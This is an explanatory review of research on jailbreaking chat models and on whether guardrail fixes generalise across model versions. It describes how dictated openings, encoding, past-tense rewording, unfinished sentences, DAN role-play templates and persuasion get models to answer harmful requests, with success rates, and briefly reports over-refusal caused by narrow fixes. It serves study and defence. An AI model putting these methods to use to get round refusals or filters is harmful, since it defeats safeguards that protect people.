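# Do chat model guardrails generalise across versions, or only block known jailbreak prompts?

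## Model versions, guardrails and jailbreak templates

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Companies such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude) train their chat models to refuse requests for help with things like weapons and fraud, and often add instructions and filters around the model. A guardrail is any such measure that makes the deployed model refuse. Users have traded jailbreaks online since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 of them from the following year or so. Meanwhile, developers kept releasing new versions of their models, and a jailbreak that worked on one version often failed on the next.

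A jailbreak prompt that worked on an old model version may fail on a new one for several reasons. The new guardrail may block the harmful request in any wording. It may block only the old prompt, in which case a paraphrase could get around it. Or the prompt may have depended on a quirk of the old version that retraining removed, intentionally or not.

### Snapshots, aliases and silent changes

A snapshot is a fixed release of a model, usually with a date in its name. For example, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 is the version of GPT-3.5 (an early ChatGPT model) that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot, so the same name can reach different models at different times. OpenAI re-pointed its alias chat-latest on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Google Cloud offers aliases for its Gemini models that switch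 automatically to each new stable version.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. On Anthropic's own interface, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for a dated snapshot, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes as a common misconception the belief that the newer dateless names come to point to different snapshots over time.

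*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) studies how robust successive GPT, Llama and Qwen models are to adversarial inputs. It distinguishes upgrades from updates. An upgrade replaces one version with another, as when gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 succeeded gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. An update is a smaller change within a version. OpenAI announces some updates by email and makes others without notice.

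For someone who uses an alias the distinction blurs. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 through its alias every week from late January 2024 and saw the scores on several classification tasks shift in mid-February. OpenAI had moved the alias from the 0613 snapshot to 0125 on 16 February. That was a change of version, but from the outside it looked like a change within one model. (They had no time to run jailbreaks every week, so the series does not show whether refusals shifted too. These are also models from before 2025, and by now a matter of history.)

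Even the published plan for an alias can be wrong. *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes OpenAI's documented plan to move the GPT-3.5 alias to 1106 on 11 December 2023. According to Liu and colleagues, the alias stayed on 0613 until February and then moved directly to 0125. A researcher who tested the alias that winter and relied on that plan would have recorded the wrong version.

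Testing a snapshot under its own name avoids this problem, but parts of the guardrail can still change. Anthropic keeps each snapshot's weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour, fixed. It may still change the systems around the model, including the safety classifiers, and it warns that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Since safety classifiers are part of the guardrail, a jailbreak could stop working on a snapshot even if its weights are unchanged. OpenAI made a harmless change without renaming its models on 25 September 2026, when it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images and advised affected customers to rerun their evaluations.

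OpenAI also retires snapshots, and outsiders ordinarily cannot repeat comparisons that used a snapshot after it is shut down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 28 September 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and 23 October 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125.

### The layers of a guardrail

A request to a deployed chat model may pass through four layers:

1. An input filter, usually a separate and smaller model, reads the prompt and can block or alter it.
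2. System instructions, which the provider or an app developer writes, reach the model together with the user's prompt and can include reminders about safety.
3. The model itself may refuse, because its developer trained it to.
4. An output filter reads the answer, often alongside the prompt, and can withhold it.

Not every product has all four, and some have more. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts defences into six stages, such as intervening while the model generates its answer and having a second model revise the answer afterwards.

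*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) represents a chat product with safety filters as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt and LLM the language model. On this account, a jailbreak succeeds only if the input filter lets the prompt through, the output filter lets the answer through, and the answer is harmful in the way the attacker wanted. Studies of attacks typically test the model without the filters, so their success rates can overstate how well the same attack would work against the full product. When two versions are compared through the full product, an apparent improvement in the newer model may instead come from a new filter.

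An outsider who sees a refusal usually cannot tell whether it came from the model's training, the system instructions, or a filter that replaced the answer with a stock message. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, treat each system as a closed box that takes a prompt and returns a response, and assume no access to its classifiers or system instructions. Liu and colleagues had the same problem explaining why the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than neighbouring versions. They found an OpenAI announcement that mentioned new systems for enforcing its usage policies but gave no detail on how these worked, so they could only guess that those systems were the cause.

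Since June 2026, OpenAI customers have been able to request moderation scores for both the prompt and the answer, and to look up blocked requests on a dashboard. This information helps them spot some interventions from outside the model, but it does not explain refusals that the model wrote itself. A high moderation score on a prompt also does not prove that a filter caused the refusal.

### Requests, templates, families and searches

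Most jailbreak prompts consist of a harmful request and a jailbreak template, the reusable text around the request. Maple and colleagues call the plain request a seed prompt and the finished jailbreak an attack prompt. They also classify the type of harm separately from the type of attack, because each kind of request can be combined with many techniques, and vice versa. A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works for many different harmful requests.

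Templates that share an idea form an attack family, even if their wording differs. Examples include role-play and re-encoding, which disguises the request in another notation. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also mentions attacks that build up over several turns of conversation and attacks that place the harmful request among harmless ones.

The boundaries between attack families are partly a matter of choice. Maple and colleagues sort single-turn attacks into four broad families, eight categories and seventeen narrower mechanisms, and place each attack according to its dominant mechanism. The choice of boundaries affects any claim that a guardrail generalises. A guardrail that blocks an unfamiliar role-play template has handled new wording, but may have been trained on many examples of the same idea. A harder test uses a held-out family, which the developer excluded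 entirely from the guardrail's training.

An automated search for jailbreaks may find prompts from any family. Liu and colleagues used three. One makes random changes to human-written templates. In the other two, one language model proposes and improves prompts while another model scores the results.

A jailbreak search that uses a model's replies tends to produce prompts that suit that model. Maple and colleagues therefore meant to exclude from their benchmark any model that had helped create its attacks, but later found that they had included one. The same concern applies to comparisons between versions. A fixed-prompt test runs the same jailbreaks on every version, which shows whether old prompts still work. To test whether working prompts can still be found, a regenerated attack repeats the search against each version. A new version can do well on the fixed-prompt test but badly against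 the regenerated attack.

### Attack success rate, baseline rate and resilience gap

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of jailbreak attempts that a judge, human or automated, counts as answering the harmful request. On its own it can mislead, because models answer some harmful requests without any jailbreak. The baseline rate is the share of the same requests that the model answers when someone asks plainly. Subtracting one from the other gives the resilience gap:

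resilience gap = attack success rate − baseline rate

In this invented example, a researcher sends 200 harmful requests to an old model snapshot and two possible successors, first on their own and then inside a jailbreak template.

| | Answered when asked plainly | Answered inside the template | Baseline rate | ASR | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old snapshot | 10 | 90 | 5% | 45% | 40 points |
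| Successor A | 10 | 20 | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Successor B | 70 | 90 | 35% | 45% | 10 points |

The gap between the rates at which a model answers requests with and without a jailbreak is much smaller for both successors than for the old snapshot, but only A has become harder to jailbreak. B's gap shrank because B now answers many of the requests without a jailbreak, which is not an improvement. The gap should therefore be reported with both rates.

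In their benchmark, Maple and colleagues put 264 requests to eight open-weight systems (models whose weights anyone can download), then repeated them using eleven attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose by 7.57 points under attack, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The change varied widely by type of content. For violent crime the share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while for sexual content it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%.

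Three of the eight systems had a negative gap overall, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Perhaps these systems could not decipher the disguised requests, or perhaps the automated judge could not decipher the answers. Maple and colleagues also suggest that the systems may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused for that reason alone. Their data cannot show which explanation is correct. If the systems refused because they recognised the form, a negative gap is little evidence of how they would treat a disguise they do not recognise.

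Jailbreak success rates from different studies are hard to compare, because judges make mistakes and studies define success differently. Some count any response without an explicit refusal. Shen and colleagues required an answer to the question and did not count a general description of the topic.

### Why the jailbreak worked, and what the update changed

Whether guardrails generalise involves two questions that are easily confused. The first is why a jailbreak works. It may exploit a weakness that many models share because of how developers build and train them, or it may exploit a quirk of one version. The second is what an update changed. The new guardrail may recognise only one wording of a request, or it may refuse the request in any wording. Answering one question does not settle the other, since all four combinations are possible.

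| | The update adds recognition of one wording | The update adds refusal in any wording |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak exploits a general weakness | The old prompt fails. Rewordings and new templates built on the same idea still work. | The old prompt fails, and so do rewordings and unfamiliar templates. Models without the update stay exposed. |
| The jailbreak exploits a quirk of one version | The old prompt fails, and might have failed without the fix. A new search may turn up new quirks. | The old prompt fails, and might have failed without the fix. A new search finds little. |

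The old prompt fails in every cell, so a test that uses only that prompt cannot distinguish the cells. In the bottom row, the developer may not have fixed anything, because retraining for an unrelated purpose could have removed the quirk.

The top left cell, a general weakness with a narrow fix, is the easiest to overlook. An update can block a particular jailbreak without repairing the general weakness it exploits, so how general the weakness is and how broad the fix is need separate evidence. One sign of a narrow fix is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. For example, a 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 refused even a simple sum inside a known jailbreak template, and Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard. If the safeguard had depended on the request itself, there would have been no reason to refuse the sum.

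Researchers hold roughly three views. The first is that jailbreaks exploit general features of language models, which persist across versions even as particular prompts stop working. The second is that jailbreaks and their fixes are both specific to one version, so results on one version are a poor guide to the next. The third is that newer guardrails have begun to stop attacks that were absent from their training. More than one of these views could be true, because a weakness could be general and a newer guardrail could still block most of the ways to exploit it.

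## The view that jailbreaks exploit general features of language models

Developers build most chat models by first pretraining them to predict text from a very large collection of writing, then training them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If pretraining leaves tendencies and abilities that safety training does not cover, every version built this way will have the same kinds of weakness.

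### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The best-known form of this argument is in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). They proposed two reasons why safety training fails, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Researchers still use these two explanations, although the models, all from 2023, are now outdated.

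Competing objectives arise because developers train one model towards several goals. It should continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Most prompts allow a reply that meets all these goals, but a jailbreak can force a choice between them. Take a template that dictates how the reply must begin:

1. The instruction about the opening looks harmless. Training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the opening.
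2. In ordinary text, a refusal hardly ever follows an opening that sounds like agreement.
3. An answer to the harmful request is now a much likelier continuation than a refusal.

Wei and colleagues checked this by changing only the opening. GPT-4 answered 22% of 32 harmful requests when the opening implied agreement, but only 6% when it was a neutral greeting, close to the 3% baseline. A different template, which ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, succeeded on 25% of the requests, but on none when they reversed its instructions. The numbers are small (22% is seven requests), but both changes had the predicted effect.

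Mismatched generalisation occurs when safety training covers fewer kinds of text than pretraining. Pretraining text contains many languages, notations and formats, and a large model learns to read a good number of them. Safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary language. The model can therefore understand a harmful prompt without having learned to refuse it. Encoded requests are the clearest example. When Wei and colleagues encoded the requests and asked for an encoded reply, GPT-4 answered 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered fewer, 3%, only because it could not decode the requests, and most of its other replies were unclear.

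Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data would not remove either cause. The training method they describe rewards a model for staying close to its pretrained version while it learns to refuse, so the conflict between goals is part of the method. Each new ability also gives safety training more to cover. They drew a similar conclusion about filters, which cannot flag a message they cannot decode.

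Wei and colleagues' results also include a likely narrow fix. Role-play templates that worked on more than half of the requests with GPT-4 never worked on Claude v1.3, which refused even a harmless request placed inside them. The researchers took this as a sign that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other methods worked on Claude v1.3.

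### How the form of a prompt can outweigh a refusal

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Pretraining sets these probabilities from patterns in ordinary writing, and researchers sometimes call the resulting expectations statistical priors. For example, after the first half of a sentence, a model is much more likely to complete the sentence than to apologise. Safety training makes refusals more likely after harmful requests, but if the form of a prompt makes a refusal very unlikely, this increase may not be enough to produce one.

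Kim, Park and Choi (2026) tested this directly in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*. They wrote 210 harmful questions both as complete questions and as unfinished sentences, using nine types of connecting phrase to lead into a continuation. They gave both forms to open-weight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and used another model to score how harmful each reply was from 0 to 1.

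On average, the models gave harmful replies to 26.4% of the complete questions and 38.4% of the incomplete ones. If the complete question is the plain request, that is a resilience gap of 12 points. Both rates are probably too high, because Kim and colleagues counted any reply scoring above 0 as harmful, although under their scoring guide replies scoring up to 0.2 contain no harmful content. With a cut-off of 0.5, the rates fall to 13.8% and 25.0%, but the gap hardly changes. The gap also appeared with all four judges they tried on replies from one Llama model. Human judges counted 24.8% of the replies to complete questions as harmful, and 47.1% of those to incomplete ones.

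The timing of refusals supports the text-continuation explanation. When a model refused an incomplete prompt, it usually finished the sentence first, and any harmful content tended to come before the refusal. Connecting phrases that led into a procedure produced harmful replies most often, while phrases that signalled a hypothetical or a correction produced them less often than complete questions did. The effect of an unfinished sentence therefore depends on which continuation it makes likely.

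This evidence applies less clearly to deployed chat products. Their software normally wraps each message in special markers that show the model where the user's turn ends and its reply begins. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding these markers lowered the rates from 32.9% for complete questions and 57.9% for incomplete ones to 16.7% and 18.2%, so the gap almost disappeared. On Qwen3-4B, the markers raised the rates from 24.3% and 32.6% to 42.4% and 65.5%. The tendency to continue a sentence may be common to all language models, but how well training counteracts it differs between them. Kim and colleagues also tested two older commercial models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Even the most effective type of phrase produced average harm scores below 0.1 on both.

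They then trained the Llama model to refuse 1,000 incomplete prompts that used three types of ending. The model clearly improved on only one of these. Among the types left out of training, it improved on one and got slightly worse on most of the others. Kim and colleagues concluded that the model had learned particular phrases rather than the general idea of a harmful continuation.

### Safety training that acts on the first few tokens

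If the opening of a reply strongly influences the rest, safety training might work mainly by changing the opening. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this was largely true of Llama-2 and Gemma, two old families of open-weight models.

Qi and colleagues began with base models, which have been pretrained but not safety-trained. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When they started its replies with the first few words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Both models had already learned in pretraining how a refusal normally continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making a model begin its reply with a refusal. The researchers then compared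 each safety-trained model with its base model, token by token, on harmful replies. The two differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

A little probability shows why this can look safe in testing. The chance of a harmful reply is a product:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful rest, given that opening)

Suppose the base model opens its reply harmfully with probability 0.9 and, after a harmful opening, continues harmfully with probability 0.9. The probability of a harmful reply is then 0.81. Safety training that cuts only the first probability, to 0.001, brings the product below 0.001, so the model passes ordinary tests. But if a jailbreak produces the harmful opening, the model still continues harmfully with probability 0.9.

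Qi and colleagues attribute this pattern to how developers train models. People rarely write replies that start to help and then refuse, so a model trained on human-written replies sees almost no examples of this. A model trained on scores of its own replies soon begins nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal. It then rarely produces a harmful opening, so training has few chances to correct how such a reply continues.

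To test the explanation, the researchers put the beginning of a harmful reply into the model's output and let the model continue. This requires some access to the reply itself, so it is not a jailbreak prompt in the usual sense. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful replies 42.1% of the time after five tokens of such a beginning and 57.0% after forty. After further training that included 256 examples of replies that start harmfully and turn into refusals, the rates dropped to 2.8% and 4.5%.

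The same training reduced the success rate of an automated search for adversarial suffixes, strings added to the end of a request, from 36.5% to 18.4%. So shallow training explains a good part of that attack's success, but the attack still worked about half as often after the deeper training.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found traces of the same problem in a standard method, where the effect of training on preferred and rejected replies still weakens later in a reply. Averaged over three models, training in stages roughly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100.

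Other studies suggest that a model may detect harm without refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found internal signs of harmfulness that became clearer as a harmful reply went on, but the researchers could read them well only at special tokens, such as the markers that open the assistant's turn. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) identified one internal pattern for harmfulness and another for refusal. Artificially strengthening either could make a model refuse harmless requests. If the two are separate, a jailbreak might suppress refusal while leaving the internal signs of harm intact. A guardrail that acted on those signs could then work against many different wordings.

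### The past-tense experiment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested the coverage of refusal training with a small change to harmful requests. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 requests, in ten categories, as questions about the past. The questions were in plain English, with no role-play, encoding or unusual instructions. They tried up to 20 rewritings of each request and counted the attack as successful if at least one produced a harmful answer. They repeated the experiment with the future tense.

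These are the success rates for some of the models, according to their GPT-4 judge:

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Allowing twenty attempts per request inflates the success rates, but it doesn't explain the whole difference, since a single past-tense attempt already succeeded on 57% of requests with GPT-4o. The choice of judge matters more. With a Llama-3 judge that counted only answers containing specific harmful details, the success rate against GPT-4o was 65% rather than 88%. Answers from o1-preview, an early reasoning model, were often too general to help an attacker much, even when the judges classified them as successes.

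Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried adversarial suffixes that other researchers had found on a different model, Vicuna. The Llama-3 judge rated these as successful on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% with GPT-4o. On the past-tense questions, GPT-4o was the more vulnerable of the two. A test that used only the old suffixes would have shown a large improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o answered most of the harmful requests when they were rephrased in the past tense. Similarly, R2D2 had the highest success rate for past-tense requests in the table, even though its developers had trained it specifically against an automated suffix search.

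The researchers next fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, a snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 394 past-tense rewritings of 50 requests, each rewriting paired with a refusal. They mixed these examples with different amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the model on the other 50 requests and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Share of past-tense refusals in the added training | Past-tense success rate | Over-refusal |
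|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model learned to refuse past-tense versions of harmful requests that were not in the added training, so it had not simply memorised prompts. But it refused reliably only after the researchers trained it on past-tense examples, and they did not test whether this helped against any other transformation. The smallest amount of this training left about a quarter of the attacks working, and the next smallest amount made the model refuse more than a fifth of the harmless requests.

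Andriushchenko and Flammarion believe that past-tense requests were unlike the examples in the original safety training. They suggest that refusals carry over between languages because models represent the same idea similarly in different languages, whereas different tenses need different representations. They did not test this. The o1 results allow another reading, in which the model recognised the possible harm but applied a rule that was too lenient on questions about the past. Summaries of its reasoning sometimes acknowledged that a request might be harmful and then treated it as acceptable because it was historical.

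### Models of 2025 and 2026

All the models in the past-tense experiment date from before 2025. The gap had not closed by late 2025, when Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, put 60 harmful requests to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. They wrote each request in several time frames, in both English and Hausa, a West African language. Across both languages, the models gave unsafe answers to 60.0% of present-tense requests, 84.4% of past-tense requests and 42.8% of future-tense requests. The English results were:

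| Model | Present | Past | Future | Gap between past and present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.3% | 83.3% | 36.7% | 45 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3% | 91.7% | 58.3% | 18 points |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60.0% | 85.0% | 43.3% | 25 points |

The baseline rates are very different from those of 2024, when most models refused nearly every direct request. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of requests. Said and Sani chose threats familiar in Nigeria, including local fraud schemes, cheating in exams and tampering with electricity meters, which the models may have had little training to refuse. An automated judge scored the answers and agreed with human experts on 86.7% of a sample, so it may sometimes have misjudged whether a historical answer was detailed enough to be harmful. With 60 requests per cell, the results show a large difference in how these models treated past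 and present on these subjects, but not that 85% of serious requests would succeed.

The future-tense results also differ from those of the earlier experiment. In 2024, requests rewritten in the future tense usually succeeded more often than direct requests, though less often than past-tense ones. In 2025, they succeeded less often than direct requests. The earlier study's 20 attempts per request and much lower baseline rates may each explain some of this difference. In both studies, the past tense worked better than the future tense.

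Evidence from 2026 is less direct. *PAST2HARM* (2026) extends the past-tense finding to models that work with images as well as text, and attributes it to safety training dominated by present-tense instructions. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) found that the open-weight model Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused 29.6% of prompts in one grammatical form but 19.4% in another with the same meaning. Some models newer than those first tested are therefore still sensitive to grammatical form. It is not known whether the newest commercial models still have the past-tense gap on the original 100 requests.

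### Does the account predict anything?

Both explanations are easy to apply once the result of a jailbreak is known. One can say that a transformation succeeded because safety training did not cover it, or failed because the training did, but outsiders rarely see the training data and so cannot check independently. Competing objectives are just as flexible an explanation, because almost any template contains instructions that could be said to compete with safety. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and says the reasons for particular failures are poorly understood. Wei and colleagues themselves acknowledged that, with closed models, they could confirm their ideas only indirectly.

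Defenders of the account reply that researchers can use it to predict where models will be vulnerable. Wei and colleagues used the two causes to design new attacks, and the strongest, a combination of several simple techniques, succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3. On 317 further requests that they had not seen while designing the attacks, the rates were 93% and 87%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) similarly uses mismatched generalisation to predict that techniques a model resists one at a time may succeed in combination, because the combination is less like anything in safety training.

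On this account, a gain in ability can also create a weakness. GPT-4, for example, could read encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. Wei and colleagues expected the same to happen as later models learned to follow encodings that GPT-4 handled badly. Testing a new version therefore means looking for failures in the abilities its predecessor lacked.

The past-tense training experiment is the best answer to the charge of circularity. Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose whether to include past-tense examples in the added training, so for that one transformation they knew what the training covered before they measured the result, rather than inferring it afterwards. When they included enough examples, the attack stopped working.

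So far the account has been better at predicting that some untried transformation will work than at predicting which one will work on a particular version. The two causes did not imply that the past tense would work better than the future tense, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion offered possible reasons only after seeing the results. Several templates that Wei and colleagues built from their principles worked on at least a third of the requests with GPT-4 but on none with Claude v1.3. The account could also turn out to be wrong about newer models. If a model correctly interpreted harmful requests in untried transformations from many families and still refused them, as developers who train for consistent refusal intend, safety training would have generalised further than Wei and colleagues expected.

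## The view that jailbreaks and their fixes belong to one version

According to the second view, jailbreaks and their fixes are specific to one version. The argument is that people find templates that suit the current model by trial and error, and the provider then blocks the ones it knows about, often by their wording. Most of the evidence concerns ChatGPT in 2023. Those models have since been replaced, although researchers were still studying that year's prompts in 2025.

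### How trial and error fits a template to one model

In 2023, users posted jailbreak templates on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Commenters often discussed whether a template worked, and users of one site, JailbreakChat, voted for the ones that did. People shared and edited the successful templates, while others disappeared. This process didn't require anyone to check whether a template would also work on another version of the model.

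This kind of selection can favour templates that work on only one version. Suppose users try 1,000 templates on a version. A hundred work because they exploit a weakness that every version shares, and 300 work because their wording happens to suit this version. Users keep all 400 because they cannot tell the two kinds apart. On the next version the 300 fail even if the provider did nothing about jailbreaks, so it looks as if a fix blocked three quarters of the known templates. Some of the 600 discarded templates might now work, but few people would think to retry them. The real proportions are unknown.

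The best-known case is DAN, short for "do anything now", a series of role-play templates built around a character free of OpenAI's rules. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that wrote *Robustness Over Time*, tested four DAN versions on 40 questions, five times each. Ten of the questions were about political campaigning and government decisions. The models answered these every time with any template, and GPT-4 also answered them without one. The last column excludes these questions.

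| Template | Date listed | Successes out of 200 | Successes out of 150, without the ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN 5.0 | 25 February 2023 | 93 | 43 |
| DAN 7.0 | 25 February 2023 | 196 | 146 |
| DAN 8.6 | 25 February 2023 | 197 | 147 |
| DAN 9.0 | 6 March 2023 | 200 | 150 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to OpenAI noticing and starting to ban the older patterns, which they say pushed users to write new ones. The table does not establish this. They have no earlier results for DAN 5.0, so it may have been weak from the start. DAN 5.0 and DAN 7.0 also have very different success rates despite carrying the same date, so the dates don't support the explanation either. The series is stronger evidence that users kept editing a template until it worked almost every time than that OpenAI was blocking the old versions.

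Shen and colleagues followed many more templates. They sorted 1,405 jailbreak prompts into 131 groups with similar wording, using edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another). About 91% of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups appeared in two sources (such as a Discord server or a website), came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger groups averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days.

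Shen and colleagues suggest that users spread the templates that worked and dropped the rest. That would fit the second view, but effectiveness cannot be the whole explanation, because sampled prompts from the smaller groups succeeded almost as often as prompts from the large ones (64% of attempts compared with 69%). Some templates may have disappeared because few people saw them.

Jailbreak prompts also seem to get longer when OpenAI updates ChatGPT. They averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts, and their average length peaked in June, September and November 2023. In each of those months OpenAI released a more capable ChatGPT with stronger security. Users may have been adding text to get past each update, but it is not clear that the extra text helped. Shen and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a template's length and its success (0.156),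 which could easily have arisen by chance.

The earliest group of jailbreak prompts, which contains the original DAN prompt and its close variants, first appeared on 8 January 2023 and stopped spreading after October. Shen and colleagues say this was "potentially" due to continued patching by companies such as OpenAI. The timing doesn't fit that explanation well, because in their tests the known templates lost most of their effect only on the 6 November snapshot. OpenAI may have changed the ChatGPT website before the snapshots. The group may also have faded because its users moved elsewhere, since most new jailbreak prompts had come from Reddit and Discord until September, when prompt-sharing websites began supplying over 75% of them.

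### How a provider fixes a reported prompt

Some Discord users asked others not to repost their jailbreak templates in public, to avoid detection. These users evidently expected companies to block any template they could find. One group of templates took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

The simplest fix is a blocklist, which rejects any prompt that contains a listed text or matches a listed pattern. Because it doesn't check what the user is asking for, it misses reworded versions of a harmful request and blocks harmless requests that use a listed template.

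A provider can instead use prompts it has collected to train a classifier, a model that sorts jailbreaks from ordinary use. The classifier learns whatever best separates the two sets of examples, which may be the wording. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, came across this shortcut while cleaning Shen and colleagues' data. They searched for a few stock phrases and found 318 likely universal jailbreaks, 223 of which they confirmed by hand. A classifier could do quite well on such data by learning the phrases alone. Learning the general subject would help less, because most jailbreak prompts are close in meaning to harmless role-play and game prompts, as Shen and colleagues found.

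The third option is to add safety training examples in which the model refuses the reported prompt. If the template always appears with a harmful request in these examples, the model can learn to refuse whenever it sees the template. To prevent this, the provider needs examples that separate the template from harmful requests, such as harmless requests inside the template (which the model should answer) and harmful requests in many other forms.

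These fixes make different predictions about a reworded prompt:

| Fix | What it may learn | What should happen to a reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | A particular text or pattern | It works once the listed text is gone. |
| Classifier | Phrases common in the collected prompts | It works more often the less it resembles those prompts. |
| Refusal examples | The template, or the idea behind it | It may work if the examples all used one template, and should usually fail if they varied widely. |

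A fix that targeted harmful intent would block the harmful request in all these wordings and still allow a harmless request in the old template. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 failed both tests. Rewording the templates restored much of their effect, and the model refused a simple sum in the old template.

Providers also have a practical reason to begin with a filter. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, and according to Piet and colleagues, the safety training of a deployed model often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more. Providers can update a separate classifier much more often. The first fix for a reported prompt may therefore leave the model, and the weakness the prompt exploited, unchanged.

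In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) compared several quick fixes on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, all released before 2025. They gave each fix a few successful jailbreaks from each of six attack strategies to learn from, along with 1,000 imitations per strategy written by another language model. They then tested each fix on new attacks that used the same strategies and on altered variants, such as attacks with a different encoding.

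All the fixes reduced the success rate on both tests. A filter that matched text patterns cut the success rate on the original strategies more than fifteenfold with a single example of each. But the performance of this filter, and of a simple classifier that used numerical summaries of the prompts, fell the most on the variants. The best fix was a language model that the researchers had trained further to recognise jailbreaks. With one example per strategy, it cut the success rate by 99.6% on the original strategies and 93.6% on the variants. Even this fix left 6.4% of the initial success rate on the variants, about 16 times the 0.4% it left on the original strategies.

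The best fix left an average jailbreak success rate of 12% across both tests without the imitations, and about 1.3% with them. This counts against a strict form of the second view, because the same method can produce a narrow fix or a broader one, depending on how many variants the provider trains on. However, the variants kept the basic strategies they came from, so they were an easier test than a held-out family.

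### What differs between models, and what they share

If jailbreaks suit particular models, different models should be vulnerable to different approaches. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with persuasion techniques on four small open-weight models, again from before 2025. For each technique, they counted how often the model gave a harmful answer when an attacker who had not yet succeeded used it.

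The models differed in which techniques worked on them. Logical argument worked on Llama-3.1-8B 53% of the time and storytelling 38%, while on Qwen2.5-7B argument worked 47% of the time and storytelling 63%. Appeals to evidence worked 34% of the time on Qwen and 10% on Llama. Gemma-2-9B was vulnerable to the narrowest range of techniques, mainly storytelling. Appeals to commitment or a relationship accounted for few successes on any model, with the highest share on Mistral-7B (30 of 383, or 7.8%) and at most 2.5% on the others.

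Storytelling and logical argument were the dominant routes to a harmful answer on all four models, as the rival view would expect if the models share a general weakness. The view that jailbreaks belong to one version is supported by differences in how the techniques ranked and in which less common ones worked. These differences could explain why a particular template works on one model and fails on another, but they are a small part of the total. Someone who knew only what worked on Llama would still have had a good idea of where to start with Qwen.

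Some of the differences may come from the attackers rather than the models. A separately trained automated attacker chose the techniques for each model and seldom or never tried many of them, so the results partly reflect those choices. Feng and colleagues say that a proper test would assign the techniques at random. They also say that a profile may be specific to one checkpoint (a saved state of a model during or after training) rather than to the model in general.

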